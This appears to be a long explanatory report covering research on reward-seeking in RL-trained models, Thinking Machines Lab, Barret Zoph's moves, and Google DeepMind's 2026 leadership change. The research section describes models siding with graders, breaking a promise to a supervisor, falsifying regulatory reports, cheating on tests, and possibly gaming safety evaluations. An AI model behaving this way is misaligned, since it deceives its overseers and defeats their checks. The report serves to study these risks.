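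The team therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training. For each imaginary state of affairs they generated about 4,600 documents, such as academic papers, company memos and news articles, that took it for granted. One set might describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), and another set users who prefer ordinary for-loops. A second copy of the same model got documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is then

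gap = rate(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − rate(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

where each rate is how often that copy's code shows the feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents include a second party that explicitly disagrees with the first because, when Højmark and colleagues gave only one party's preference, the models assumed everyone else shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents in which a fictional EU law required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law and wrote comprehensions.

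They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of an RL run for OpenAI's o3 model that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, more than six months after Zoph left. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairs of parties and two directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoint to the late one in every pairing that involved the grader. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two, and the team doesn't know why.

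The rise might occur because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. The flat pairings alone don't rule this out, since a model indifferent between users and leadership would show no gap however well it had learned their tastes. Højmark and colleagues examined this separately, along with the later checkpoints' longer reasoning, and found that neither adequately explained the rise.

The researchers repeated the test with honesty because quotation marks and for-loops are harmless. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The first copy broke its promise 40% of the time at the early checkpoint and 87% at the late one, while the second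 went from 24% to 9%. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The informative number is the gap between the copies, which grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The 87% does not show that the documents taught the late checkpoint to lie, because it broke its promise about that often before training on any of them. The copy that learned from the documents that the grader rewards honesty became honest. At the early checkpoint, both copies kept their promises much more often than the original, probably because all the documents dwell on honesty.

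To check the method against known answers, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with one meant to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method identified all three correctly on short Python tasks. On the other three task sets, it rated the version trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training and to the original model's own leaning that way. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, whose cheating Redwood had independently judged to be weaker.

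In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but found no increase in reward-seeking. This was a training course project covering one model, so it doesn't refute the July study. Olmo may have had too little RL, or the wrong sort, for reward-seeking to develop. But outsiders can inspect Olmo's checkpoints and vigji's code, while they can't inspect the intermediate stages of o3. For now, the best evidence that reward-seeking grows during RL comes from a single training run.

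If reward-seeking does grow, the usual remedies look weaker. Developers who catch a model misbehaving normally train it to stop, but a reward-seeking model may learn only that someone checks for that behavior. It would also do well on safety evaluations, since those are graded too. Højmark and colleagues conclude that laboratories should audit checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, rather than look for it only after release. The people who run RL and post-training are the ones who can arrange this.

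### Which traits spread during training

Apollo Research's December study, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), addresses the more general question of why some traits become more common during RL. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait spread. Discussion of the subject had relied mostly on verbal arguments. The team tested the framework on several models and RL set-ups.

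*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* approaches a similar problem with the Price equation, which George Price devised to describe evolution:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

In RL, z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the factor by which training raises or lowers that answer's weight, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is selection, in which traits that go together with reward become more common. The second term is transmission, which covers changes in the trait itself.

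In an invented example, 40% of a model's answers mention the tests. Those answers succeed 70% of the time, and the rest succeed 50% of the time. If training weights answers by their success, the average weight is 0.58, and the share that mention the tests rises to 0.28 / 0.58, or 48%. This would happen even if mentioning the tests didn't help. Perhaps the model mentions them when it has read the instructions carefully, and the careful reading earned the reward. The habit still spreads, which is presumably what "hitchhiking" in the title means.

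The traits in the experiment were features inside the network that the researchers had isolated with a sparse autoencoder. They tracked three during GRPO training on GSM8K: one that initially correlated with correct answers, one that correlated with wrong answers, and a neutral one. They held the trait scores fixed so that only selection could act. A feature's initial correlation with reward matched the direction it moved but not how far, and the features leveled off while the model's accuracy was still improving. The result suggests that developers could get some warning of a trait's spread by measuring what it correlates with early on, though school mathematics is very different from deception.

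The variety of the training may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when RL favors reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about reward, over behavior that earns reward without such reasoning. Its hypothesis is that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if there is enough variety, even if it starts out very rare.

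Simple arithmetic, much cruder than that model, shows why this could happen. Suppose a trick specific to one environment starts out 1,000 times as likely as a general strategy of pleasing the grader. Suppose also that both succeed equally well, and that each of 1,000 training updates multiplies the weight of whatever it reinforces by 1.01. With one environment, both grow equally and the trick keeps its lead. With ten environments that each need a different trick, each trick gets only 100 updates and grows 2.7-fold, while the general strategy gets all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold. The general strategy ends up nearly eight times as likely as each trick.

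This is awkward for developers because they also want variety. They add environments to make a model more widely capable, and the standard way to remove a bad habit is to add situations where it is no longer rewarded. That should still work for most bad habits, but not for reward-seeking if it earns reward in every environment that has a grader. The same reasoning applies to good general habits, though, and a sincere effort to do what the user asked also works almost everywhere.

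OpenAI has some evidence that good behavior learned through RL can also generalize. It added a small share of data rewarding beneficial traits to an otherwise ordinary RL mixture, and reported that alignment improved broadly, including in situations the data didn't cover. A model that had only learned that graders reward good behavior might get the same scores. OpenAI could check by running the July study's test on a model trained this way, using documents in which the grader no longer rewards the good behavior.

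## Thinking Machines Lab and the return to OpenAI, 2024 to June 2026

Zoph had probably been working for some months on the company that Murati announced in February 2025 when he gave the Stanford seminar that January. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, lists six founders of Thinking Machines Lab: Murati as chief executive, Zoph as chief technology officer, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. Many of the early staff came from OpenAI too. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* (2026) reports that 20 colleagues left with Murati.

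In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion in its seed round, a start-up's first major funding from outside investors. In their Fortune analysis, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) call it the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history. Investors valued the company at about $12 billion even though it had no product. They were investing mostly in its staff, so it mattered a good deal whether those people stayed.

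Palazzolo reported in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* that Meta offered several Thinking Machines researchers large pay packages that summer to join its new AI laboratory, and that all of them declined. Murati sent her staff a flattering news report about Meta's attempt to recruit them. But Tulloch joined Meta late that year, becoming the first of the six founders to leave.

### Tinker

The company released its first product, Tinker, to a limited group of testers in October 2025. Kahn and Goldman describe it as a tool that makes it easier for AI researchers and developers to fine-tune open language models, whose weights anyone can download. Through Tinker, the company sells outsiders a version of the work that Zoph had managed inside OpenAI. A law firm might use it to make a model that drafts contracts in the firm's own style, and a university group might use it to try a new training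 method on a model too big for its own computers.

Much of the difficulty in that work comes from coordinating GPUs. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so engineers have to spread it over many that constantly exchange results, and one failure can stop the whole run. According to Contrary Research, Tinker handles the scheduling, synchronization and recovery, and keeps the GPUs busy by sharing them across runs. Customers can then concentrate on their data and training method.

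Rumage (2026), in *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, names low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as one of the techniques behind the service. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a model. LoRA leaves the original numbers alone and trains a small addition to each of the big tables of weights:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose the original table W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. B might then have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A would have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, but B and A together contain only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

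This saves a lot of memory, because training stores several extra values for each number it adjusts. A common recipe needs about 16 bytes for each number being trained and 2 bytes for each one that stays fixed. For a model with 70 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning would take about 1,120 gigabytes. With the proportions above, LoRA would take about 150, of which 140 hold the frozen model. Neither figure includes the memory for processing the text itself. Several customers can also share one frozen copy at once, each with a separate addition.

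Because LoRA trains only a small addition to the model, it can't absorb as much new material as full fine-tuning can. It therefore works better for changing a model's style or sharpening a skill than for teaching it a large new field. It can also work well for reinforcement learning, where a long attempt may yield only a single number to learn from.

According to Kahn and Goldman, Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that the company was discussing new funding at a valuation of $50 billion, a little over four times the July figure (The Decoder mistakenly reports "more than five times"). Tinker was still the company's only product.

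### The events of January 2026

On Wednesday 14 January, Murati told an all-staff meeting that she had fired Zoph. The Information, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Metz and Sam Schoenholz each posted in the company's Slack during the meeting that they were quitting. Murati then wrote on X that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph and that Soumith Chintala would be the new chief technology officer. Chintala co-created PyTorch, a software library that AI researchers use to build and train neural networks.

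Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, answered with her own post announcing that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were returning to OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Mira Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab, is losing two of its co-founders* reports that the two announcements came 58 minutes apart. Simo wrote that the hiring had been in the works for several weeks. Zoph shared her post and said he was "super excited" to join the team, according to a Benzinga story carried by Finviz. He would report to Simo, and Metz and Schoenholz would report to him.

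Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reported on Thursday to be leaving, Guy for OpenAI. Counting Tulloch, the company had lost three of its six founders within eleven months of its launch. Several investors told The Information that the news had completely surprised them.

### The accounts of the dismissal

Murati's post on X gave no reason for the dismissal. Unnamed people gave differing accounts of what she told her staff. One told The Information that she had cited "unethical conduct". Another article in The Information, also citing an unnamed person, gave the reasons as poor performance and speaking with competitors. The reporter Kylie Robison had published the phrase "unethical conduct" on Wednesday, before Murati's post, and The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* notes that Robison had two sources for it.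 These accounts are compatible, since Murati may have given several reasons.

The Wall Street Journal later reported, in a longer account summarized by The Independent, that Murati told employees there had been problems with both Zoph's performance and his conduct. The Journal described a contentious meeting at which Zoph and two others argued that he should have more decision-making power. It said Murati responded by asking why he hadn't been doing his job in recent months, and fired him two days later. The Journal's sources also spoke of a workplace relationship.

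Zoph disputed the company's account, telling the Journal that Thinking Machines fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company". He said that it had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as the reason, and that any suggestion otherwise was "false and defamatory". The Journal had also reported that he moved in July 2025 to a technical role with fewer responsibilities. Zoph replied that managers commonly return to individual technical work, and that he had done so for two months and taken part in several projects. He said he had also taken time off in the winter because of an illness and a death in his family.

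Simo's account of the order of events matches Zoph's. In a memo to OpenAI staff, reported by Bloomberg and WIRED, she wrote that Zoph told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. She mentioned the talk that he was fired for unethical conduct and added, "We do not share these concerns." Simo presumably learned of the Monday conversation from Zoph, so her memo does not independently confirm it. The reasons attributed to Murati are similarly uncertain because they reached the press second-hand.

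The most serious claim is that Zoph shared confidential information with competitors. WIRED attributed it to a source close to Thinking Machines and could not verify it. The Decoder, Gizmodo and Finviz all repeated the claim from WIRED, so their reports add no evidence. A milder charge is that Zoph spoke with competitors. OpenAI said it had spent weeks negotiating to hire him, so he was certainly in contact with one, but people can negotiate for a job without sharing confidential information.

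Both sides say Zoph was dismissed on Wednesday after a conversation two days earlier, but they disagree about why. The contentious meeting the Journal reported may be the conversation in Simo's memo. Knowing the exact order of events wouldn't settle the cause, because Murati could have had complaints about Zoph's work well before he mentioned leaving, and the prospect of his leaving could also have prompted her to act. Kahn and Goldman asked Zoph, OpenAI and Thinking Machines for comment that week, but none responded on the record.

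### Why young laboratories lose their founders

Kahn and Goldman treat the departures as one case of a wider problem among "neo labs", their term for young firms such as Thinking Machines that try to build general-purpose models and compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 and then lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta. The Chinese start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built competitive models, but Kahn and Goldman point out that they recruit from a different pool of people.

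Pay comes first in their analysis. Even a start-up with $2 billion can't pay many employees the high six- or seven-figure cash salaries that the largest companies reportedly offer. It can offer shares, but their future value is uncertain. Google and Meta pay partly in publicly traded shares, and have let some researchers turn them into cash within months. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in January 2026, but both had talked about going public within a year or two.

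A hypothetical researcher owns 0.5% of a start-up. The stake is worth $60 million on paper at a valuation of $12 billion, and would be worth $250 million at $50 billion. A rival offers $50 million in shares that the researcher can soon sell. If the start-up will end up worth either $50 billion or nothing, staying has the higher expected value as long as the chance of success is above 20%. Many people would still take the $50 million at 30% or 40%, because the first $50 million changes a person's life more than the next $200 million.

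Each departure also makes success less likely for those who remain, so one resignation can lead to others. Axios made the same point about AI labs in general in June, and added that one or two important hires can attract more people in the same way.

One unnamed former OpenAI researcher in contact with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return. The previous summer, though, researchers at the start-up had turned down large offers from Meta, perhaps because they liked OpenAI better than Meta or because they trusted the start-up more in its first months. The former researcher also speculated that Simo saw a chance to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising.

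The second reason is computing power. A young laboratory has few customers, so it can use nearly all its computing for research, while established companies have to divide theirs between experiments, training and serving a large public. But established companies have spent billions on data centers and buy so many chips that Nvidia treats them as priority customers, and Google designs its own chips. A researcher at a start-up may have first claim on a small supply instead of a small share of a huge one. Which is better depends on how large an experiment the researcher wants to run.

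Kahn and Goldman's third reason is product direction. In January Thinking Machines had one product and had said little about its business plans. The former OpenAI researcher described some frustration inside the company about the direction of its products, but said it had been resolved more recently. Kahn and Goldman also noted that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz would work under Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, rather than Mark Chen, its head of research. They thought this might mean the three wanted to do more applied work than Thinking Machines had allowed. That interpretation now looks doubtful for Zoph, who gave up the commercial job after five months and then took a research post.

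The Journal's report suggests another reason missing from this list, which is authority. If its account of the meeting is right, Zoph and two colleagues wanted him to have more say in how the company was run. Founders of equal standing in their field can easily disagree about who decides, and more money or chips would not resolve that. Axios also includes confidence in a company's leadership among the things top researchers weigh when choosing an employer.

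### Five months in OpenAI's enterprise business

Back at OpenAI, Zoph ran the business with corporate customers. WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) associates this role with contracts, pricing, deployment support, and handling customers' more serious complaints. A company that buys an AI system for thousands of employees usually negotiates what it will cost as use grows, who will connect it to the company's own files and software, and who will help when it gives wrong answers.

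Zoph's earlier work was relevant to this because many of the faults that annoy corporate customers come from post-training, such as when a model ignores part of an instruction, uses a tool badly or refuses a harmless request. Someone who had run a post-training team could tell which of these OpenAI could fix soon. He would also have learned which faults lost OpenAI sales, and that could be useful on Gemini, since Google sells to many of the same kinds of customers.

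Zoph's departure became public on 19 June, about five months after he arrived. That is a short time to judge a record in corporate sales, where a large contract can take months to agree. Four days later, Axios called the departure unexplained. WinBuzzer also found no public cause, and cautioned that the January allegations were background, not a proven reason for his leaving. It also asked who would take over his customers and contracts.

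Zoph announced his move roughly ten weeks after he left OpenAI in June. He may already have been talking to Google by then, or he may have started looking only after he left. The timing is equally consistent with both.

### Thinking Machines since January

On 10 March, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a partnership with Nvidia to install at least one gigawatt of the chipmaker's next-generation Vera Rubin systems. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia also made a "significant investment" in the company, but the announcement didn't include the amount. The partners aimed to begin installing the systems in early 2027, so researchers wouldn't get the extra computing power right away.

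Murati said little in public until June. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) describes her first appearance in 18 months, where she argued that AI has too few structural checks and previewed the company's "interaction models". The company describes these as an AI system built for interactive collaboration.

On 15 July the company released its own large language model, Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts transformer, the kind of network that Zoph had worked on at Google Brain. The model can take in up to a million tokens at once. The company trained it from scratch and let anyone download the weights. Zoph had left six months earlier, and it is not publicly known how much of the design dates from his time there.

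Two smaller models followed, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) in July and Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) in November:

| Model | Announced | Total parameters | Active for each token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July 2026 | 276 billion | 12 billion | 4.3% |
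| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 594 billion | 17 billion | 2.9% |

The company described the first Inkling as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", in a statement quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models. It recommended the model as a base for customization, which customers could do on Tinker. Giving the model away could therefore bring in business, because adapting a model of 975 billion parameters takes a great deal of hardware, which Tinker rents out.

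Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI in China, in the last phase of training Inkling. This is consistent with the statement that Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch, meaning it didn't start from another company's weights.

Inkling 2 Small was a much bigger step. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave it 31 points on its general index, up from 13 for Inkling-Small (*Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). That equalled the score of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from Zoph's new employer, at its "high" setting. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Inkling 2 Small scored 25%, compared with 5% for Inkling-Small and 11% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its medium setting. Sonnet did much better on Terminal-Bench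 4.0, scoring 30% to Inkling 2 Small's 13%.

Some of the improvement came from longer answers. Inkling 2 Small generated about 150,000 tokens per task in the index, four times as many as Inkling-Small, and cost almost six times as much to run. On a test of factual knowledge, it improved mainly by declining to answer more often. It attempted 53% of the questions, compared with 77% for Inkling-Small, and answered 34% of all questions correctly, up only slightly from 32%. Attempts that were not fully correct fell from about 45% of all questions to 19%.

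Thinking Machines attributed the gains to improvements at every step of training, including more efficient pre-training and "a large, unified RL run". The company evidently still had enough people to do serious reinforcement learning after losing Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. It kept the weights of Inkling 2 Small private while outside testers checked the model's safety, and planned to publish them a week later. Artificial Analysis said the release would make the model the highest-scoring open-weights model developed outside China.

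Staff nonetheless continued to leave, including Rafael Rafailov, who went to Google DeepMind. A third of the team had left, some for Meta, according to Стаценко (2026) in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, a 6 November report for the Russian business site rb.ru.

The company also took a long time to raise more money. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* reported talks over a round of at least $1 billion, likely led by the existing investor Accel, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. On 6 September, Dina (2026), again citing The Information, reported in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that the round would total $5 billion to $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. The company would presumably spend some of Nvidia's money on Nvidia chips.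 According to Стаценко, the company was still preparing in November to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion. That valuation was a fifth lower than the one discussed before Zoph's dismissal, but more than three times that of the seed round.

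## The leadership change at Google DeepMind in August 2026

Google announced a change of leadership at Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, three weeks before Zoph announced his return. The news came in two staff memos, which Google published as Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis stepped down as the laboratory's chief executive, and Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge. Pichai also announced that Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years at Google. Three other prominent colleagues left with Dean.

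| Person | Before 5 August | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind; head of Isomorphic Labs | Chair of Google DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet; head of Isomorphic Labs |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind; Google's chief AI architect | Senior vice president of Google DeepMind; Google's chief AI architect |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist of Google DeepMind; technical co-lead of Gemini | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
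| Oriol Vinyals | Vice president of research; technical co-lead of Gemini | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
| Sanjay Ghemawat | Google Senior Fellow | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
| Quoc Le | Google Fellow; co-founder of Google Brain | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and had run the merged laboratory since 2023. He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AI about as smart as people) was close, and that he wanted time to help influence what came next. He will advise Kavukcuoglu from London and spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) quotes a public post in which he gave much the same reasons. Cai's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* reports that an Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters he would have few direct reports. He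 can therefore still advise on Gemini but no longer manages the people who build it.

Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu responsibility for developing the Gemini models, for "Frontier AI research", and for the teams behind the Gemini app and Google's AI tools for developers. Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years and started its deep-learning team. He also led the work on DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, one of Zoph's two fields. In his own memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he said that his main concern was a clear path to delivering the planned Gemini models, and that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

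Kavukcuoglu now reports only to Pichai, which *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) identifies as the real difference. Several reports of the change stressed that he would report to Pichai, but he already did in one of his two jobs. *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Pichai made him chief AI architect in June 2025, a senior vice president's post that reported directly to Pichai. In his other job, as chief technology officer, he still worked under Hassabis.

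### Discovery Loop

Pichai's memo named only Dean and Ghemawat as founders of the new company, Discovery Loop, but press reports the same day added Vinyals and Le. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's aim as automating research in machine learning, science and engineering. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Dean told The New York Times that working outside a public company would leave the founders freer to make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest.

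Google is a founding investor and will also supply cloud computing, so it keeps a stake in whatever the four discover and gains a customer, but it loses their daily work on Gemini. According to *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), Ghemawat and Le were both Google Fellows, a title for the company's top dozen or so technical contributors. Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini's development with Noam Shazeer, who left for OpenAI in June.

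Zoph was returning to Google, but Le, Shazeer and Dean, three of the most senior people he had published with there, had left that summer.

### The delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google sells Gemini in several sizes. Pro is the large flagship, and Flash is smaller, faster and cheaper. Gemini 3 briefly put Google ahead of its competitors in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. At its developer conference in May, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash. eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target* quotes Google's promise from the stage that 3.5 Pro would "roll out to everyone next month".

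Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, counts three missed deadlines for the model but dates only two, June and mid-July. The model was still unreleased on 3 September, a week after Zoph's announcement, when Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) contrasted its absence with the rapid release of smaller models.

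Weak coding performance was the main obstacle to releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* relays a Bloomberg report that Google changed the model's training data in late June to improve its coding, with disappointing results. eWeek, which relies on the same report, attributes that detail to a single Bloomberg source. In Reuters's *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai (2026) independently cites two people who said Google had delayed the model by two months because internal tests showed it trailing competitors in areas such as coding. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that 3.5 Pro was in testing and acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and agents.

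Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Gemini 3.6 Flash, then Google's strongest released model, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on his company's general index. That would make Google sixth or seventh among developers. 설 (2026), in *이대로는 안 된다"⋯AI 경쟁 격화에 다급해진 구글, 딥마인드 '본사 통제' 강화*, a report for a Korean news site, wrote that among individual models, 3.6 Flash shared eleventh place with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and a version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Hill-Smith also said that Google's models were significantly behind on tests of coding agents. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, put the coding gap at roughly six months but didn't say how he measured it.

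These rankings are a little unfair to Google's researchers because they compare a small, cheap model with other companies' best, but they fairly describe what a customer could buy. The newest flagship Google had on sale was six months old, and Google's own small model had overtaken it. Google kept improving the Flash line that month. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash arrived three weeks after 3.6 Flash and was substantially better at software engineering.

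Accounts of how Google fell behind in coding differ somewhat. One engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its competitors were working on coding and agents. Two of Cai's sources said coding had too few resources because of a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders. A single person in charge could settle the disagreements and change the priorities fairly quickly. Getting more chips would take longer, although Kavukcuoglu may be able to divide the existing ones with less conflict. Another of Cai's sources said that senior people in Google's cloud business, which competes with the laboratory for chips, expected his appointment to ease those tensions.

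Google began trying to catch up well before the reshuffle. Fortune cites a report in The Information that the company had assembled a "strike team" for coding by April, with Kavukcuoglu and Google co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved. Brin, who holds no executive title, told hundreds of employees at a meeting that month that the laboratory had to move faster. He regards better coding models as a step towards AI that can improve itself, and Cai reports that he used his influence to steer resources in that direction.

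### Teams moved into corporate Google

On 6 August, the day after the memos, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu held a meeting for the whole laboratory. Two people told Reuters that the leaders announced at the meeting that several nontechnical teams would move from Google DeepMind into Google's corporate reporting structure. Cai first reported this on 12 August, and 설's article the next morning repeats the Reuters report, so the claim still depends on those two people. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the laboratory's structure.

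Cai doesn't list the "nontechnical" teams, but the word suggests functions such as communications or human resources. Google went further at the end of August, when it was transferring a unit of about 90 people that works on responsible AI from the laboratory to global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) credits the story to Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal, who had seen the internal email announcing the transfer. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the transfer as part of a wider reorganization in early September.

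This unit tests whether Google's models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. This work is hard to describe as nontechnical, so the unit may not be among the teams the leaders mentioned on 6 August. According to Shopifreaks, staff told managers that the transfer would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building.

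Google itself had made the second of those arguments in April 2024, when its memo *Building for our AI future* announced that other responsible-AI teams would move into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Testing can still work at a distance if the testers get early access to models and someone has to act on their findings. It is not publicly known whether either condition is met. Both matter for Zoph's job because this unit checks how a model behaves after post-training.

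The Gemini app team had joined the laboratory in October 2024, as Google announced in *The AI opportunity*. While other groups were moving out, Pichai kept the team there under Kavukcuoglu, according to his memo. Together, the transfers have made Google DeepMind less like a self-contained company with its own support staff and more like the division of Google that builds and ships Gemini.

### London, Mountain View and the laboratory's independence

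Three engineers at the laboratory told Nolan anonymously that they saw the reshuffle as a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They also thought the laboratory had lost some independence because its chief executive was not replaced. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports a spokesperson as saying that Hassabis's and Dean's departures from the old line-up were unconnected, despite coming on the same day.

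The engineers and the spokesperson were partly talking about different things, since where most leaders work is a separate question from who makes the decisions. Google itself told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu, who moved from London to Mountain View in 2025, would have the final say on the laboratory's major decisions. Even without the anonymous engineers' accounts, this shows that final authority over Google DeepMind has moved from London to California.

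However, Kavukcuoglu had taken over Gemini's development more than a year earlier, according to five of Cai's sources. Hassabis's memo supports their account, since he wrote that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "as they have been for a while". For Gemini, the change therefore seems to have made an existing arrangement official. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, cited in The Week's *Google*, a digest of press commentary, took this view and thought the change would remove some infighting and bureaucracy.

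The larger change concerns research outside Gemini. Hassabis had protected a wide range of it, and three of Cai's sources said that staff under some of the departing leaders had unusual freedom to work on projects unrelated to training Gemini. Google didn't immediately say what would happen to those teams. Its promise of research autonomy consists of the spokesperson's statement and assurances at the staff meeting that daily work would stay the same. Kavukcuoglu could keep that promise fully, but he put the Gemini roadmap first in his memo. What happens to those projects over the following year will be better evidence of research autonomy than the promise or the engineers' fears.

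The change in job title is weaker evidence that Google wants to run the laboratory as one of its divisions. Some employees told Axios that they saw it as a demotion for the laboratory, because Hassabis had been chief executive and his successor, Kavukcuoglu, is only a senior vice president. Kavukcuoglu had held that rank since 2025, so he was not demoted himself. Still, Pichai chose not to make him chief executive, which fits a plan to run the laboratory as a division.

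### Whether Hassabis was pushed

Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that nobody had forced Hassabis out. They said he had been handing over his duties for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and preferred science. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* summarizes a harsher report based on a dozen sources. According to this summary, the change had been in the works for months, followed executives' frustration with Hassabis and strengthened Brin's influence. It also says that Kavukcuoglu has a desk next to Brin's.

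Both accounts could be true. Hassabis may have lost interest in the job while his colleagues came to want someone else in it. Albergotti's sources were well placed to describe what Hassabis wanted, but they may have known less about what other executives were saying. People close to Hassabis also have reason to present his exit kindly.

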